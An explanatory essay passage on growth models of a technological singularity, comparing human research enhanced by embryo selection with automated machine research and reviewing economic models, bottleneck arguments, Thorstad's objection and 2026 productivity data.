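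A small average gain in IQ can still add many people at the top of the range. If every child gained 2.5 points, 1.7 times as many people would exceed an IQ of 145, which about one person in 740 does now. With a gain of 11.5 points, more than nine times as many would. But the effect is proportional to the number of parents who take part. If one child in a hundred had the larger gain, the number of people above 145 would rise by only 8 percent. Moreover, most people with high test scores work in occupations other than research.

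Selection would also take decades to affect research. Benjamin Jones estimates that great innovators began productive research at about age 31 at the end of the twentieth century, so a child selected in 2027 would reach that age in 2058. Laboratory selection over several generations could make the first group of children more able, but they would not grow up any faster. They could not use their greater ability to improve the method for the next group until they had finished training, so each round of this feedback would take about three decades.

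Suppose, very optimistically, that each round doubled what the average researcher achieves and that rounds came every 28 years. This would increase effective research effort by 2.5 percent a year and technology by about 0.8 percent a year, with β at 3. That would offset the end of population growth but fall far short of a tenfold jump. To raise the 41-fold total to the required 200-fold, enhancement would have to make the average researcher about five times as productive at the same time as all the other changes took place.

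Hanson doubts that such gains would continue after people had made the easy ones. Selection has such a limit, because it can only choose among gene variants that the parents carry. Once nearly all embryos have the favourable version of a gene, there is little left to gain by selecting for it. Gene editing could introduce new variants, but biologists would first have to find out which ones help, and that research may also get harder.

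Research by people selected as embryos would still be human-driven. A brain implant that proposed hypotheses itself would be different, because the ideas would come from a program that its maker could copy.

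## The same models with machine researchers added

When β is positive, human research alone cannot produce a singularity, because people take decades to raise and train and richer societies have fewer children. Machine researchers would face neither limit. A company could double their number by buying twice as many chips, or by using better software that halves the computing power each one needs. Research effort would then rise with technology again, as it did when better farming fed more people, so ε, which measures how strongly the research workforce responds to technology, would again be positive. A singularity would still require λε to exceed β.

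### How automation raises ε

Suppose machines do all the research but share production with people. Output is A × K^a × L^(1−a), where K is the stock of machines, L is a constant number of workers and a is the weight of machines in production. If investment keeps K in proportion to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)), so ε equals 1/(1−a).

Economists usually put a at about one third, which makes ε 1.5. With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth still fades, even though machines do all the research. Growth is constant if a is two thirds and accelerates toward a singularity if a is higher. If machines also did all the production, and people invested a constant share s of output in new machines, the number of machines would grow at the rate sA. That rate rises with technology, so no positive β could prevent a singularity.

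In the more detailed model of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), output likewise becomes infinite in finite time once machines do enough of the tasks in both production and research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone may not transform growth, while automating production alone would speed it up dramatically. In the second case, people could still do all the research, but the extra growth would come from machines building more machines rather than from faster discovery.

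### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put human and machine research effort into the same idea production function, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Human effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent. The machine path begins once AI systems together contribute as much to research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades.

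They estimated in 2025 that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold and the models became ten times as efficient. Their conservative case assumes only fivefold annual growth, with training runs no longer getting larger and AI not speeding up its own improvement.

| Path | Growth in research effort per year | Research effort after ten years | Technology after ten years |
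|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 4% | 1.5 times | 1.13 times |
| A century of progress in a decade | about 100% | at least 600 times | 3.5 times |
| Machines, conservative case | fivefold | 10 million times | about 50 times |

By their calculation, the conservative case produces more than 300 years of progress at the human rate. (Solving the equation in continuous time gives a 33-fold rise in technology, or about 280 years.)

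In the calculation, thinking is the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for laboratories, drug trials and experiments that must be done in sequence would slow progress. But they argue that AI could design much better experiments, and that mathematics and computer science could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine did not advance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also report an alternative suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which technology growth rises with the logarithm of research effort, as in Lee's population model. Ten million times the effort raises growth only 13-fold, from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, even if ideas never get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, the rise is smaller. They concede that a century of progress in a decade is then no longer a clear prediction. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay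 a technological singularity* makes a related argument about the limits of parallel research.

### When some tasks still need people

Fast progress in mathematics cannot make up for slow progress elsewhere if research depends on its slowest parts. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed this in 2017 with a model in which production and research consist of many essential tasks. Explosive growth is possible in the model if machines do every task, but otherwise the tasks left to humans can limit growth.

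How much they hold back depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below one, every task is a "weak link": even an infinite amount of the others leaves total output finite. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the ceiling for research. If L people do the tasks that machines cannot, and machines do a share α of all tasks with unlimited computing power, research capacity is at most

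L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

The table shows how many times higher than with people alone this ceiling is.

| Share of research tasks machines can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

At σ = 0.5, machines would have to do about 96 percent of research tasks to raise research effort 600-fold, the increase needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Jones similarly concludes that a large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Jones gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert".

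In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had automated no tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most past growth therefore depended on people inventing machines and handing work over to them. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year.

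They then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until machines take over the last human tasks around 2060.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a singularity could come much sooner if AI automates research. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if, together, these feedback loops outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

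Bottlenecks do not change that result if automation spreads fast enough. The ceiling formula suggests why, since halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples the ceiling at σ = 0.5. Human tasks can therefore limit research at every moment without stopping it from accelerating, as long as their share keeps shrinking quickly. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is largely about how quickly that share will shrink.

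### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, examines whether AI research could accelerate without more chips or people. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the research output from a given amount of computing power on those tasks. Raising capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. Raising efficiency acts like population growth because the same chips can run more AI researchers, but it doesn't enable AI to do the tasks that still need people.

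A runaway therefore requires both to improve fast enough. If η is the percentage rise in efficiency when AI technology improves by 1 percent, and μ is the percentage fall in the share of human-only tasks, the two conditions are

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The first is the earlier condition λε > β with η in place of ε. Tadepalli divides the left side of each condition by the right side, so a ratio above one means the condition holds.

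| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of a runaway, because it depends on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of simulations.

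The capability estimate depends on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Tadepalli assumes horizons double every 131 days. In November 2026 METR, which measures them, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days). That faster rate would raise the capability estimate to around 4.1 but would not relax the efficiency constraint.

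The model omits the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, and limits on that computing power could prevent a runaway even if both conditions hold. Machines never take over all research tasks in the model, so it doesn't cover what would happen if they did. Estimates of efficiency growth, the most important input, differ by a factor of ten.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow explosively. To show how much such claims assume, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that such an unusual growth path needs strong evidence, and that a period of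 fast growth is not enough. World population also seemed to follow a hyperbola until its growth slowed.

He adds that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. This argument is weaker against machine researchers than against humans, because the number of machines could grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable, since Tadepalli's intervals for both conditions extend well below one.

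### Signs in the economy

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for whether a machine-driven takeoff has begun. An economy needs labour, energy and materials as well as computing, so fast computers alone are not enough for a singularity. One can occur only if producers can readily replace those other inputs with information technology, that is, if the elasticity of substitution is above one.

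*Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Hanson on an early draft, describes a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, in which capital improves by a steady 10 percent a year. In the simulation, economic growth accelerates even though innovation does not, because capital's share of income grows.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six indicators from Nordhaus's article, including rising productivity growth, a rising capital share of income, and a rising ratio of capital to output. According to Hanson, four of the six predictions in the early draft had the wrong sign. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that productivity growth was slowing and that Nordhaus expected no singularity before 2100.

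Nordhaus also examined whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are quickly getting cheaper. In data on 89 kinds of consumption going back to 1929, they generally did not shift enough to raise those goods' share of spending. Slow-improving sectors therefore tend to increasingly hold back overall growth.

A runaway in human research would also raise productivity growth, but capital would not need to replace workers or take a growing share of income. Of the indicators listed above, only rising productivity growth would be expected in both cases, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

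The latest productivity figures show no such rise. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), from the investment firm GSFM, gives 2.9 percent for the year to the first quarter.

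Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell, and concluded that AI was already contributing a great deal. GSFM is more sceptical, arguing that building data centres raises measured output but takes little labour, so output per hour can rise even if AI hasn't made most workers more productive.

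The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes American productivity as alternating between long periods of fast growth, as in the late 1990s, and slow growth, as in the 2010s. A few years of 2 to 3 percent growth could be another fast period, but that is far short of a tenfold jump.

### Records that mix human and machine work

Even a clear acceleration would now be little evidence about human research alone, because AI does a growing share of the work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the leading American AI companies would automate large parts of their research and engineering during the year. Tadepalli cites such companies' reports that AI has sped up their research.

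The change extends well beyond AI companies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because the most productive scientists may have been the first to adopt it. But paper counts now combine human-driven research with work whose central idea came from a program.

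Older records, such as the data of Bloom and colleagues and of Fort and colleagues, avoid this problem. For recent years, what people would have achieved without AI must partly be estimated. Subtracting AI's contribution would not give the answer, because AI also affects which problems people choose and where talented researchers and money go. Economists can project the older trends forward, but they have no present-day research system without AI to check the result against.
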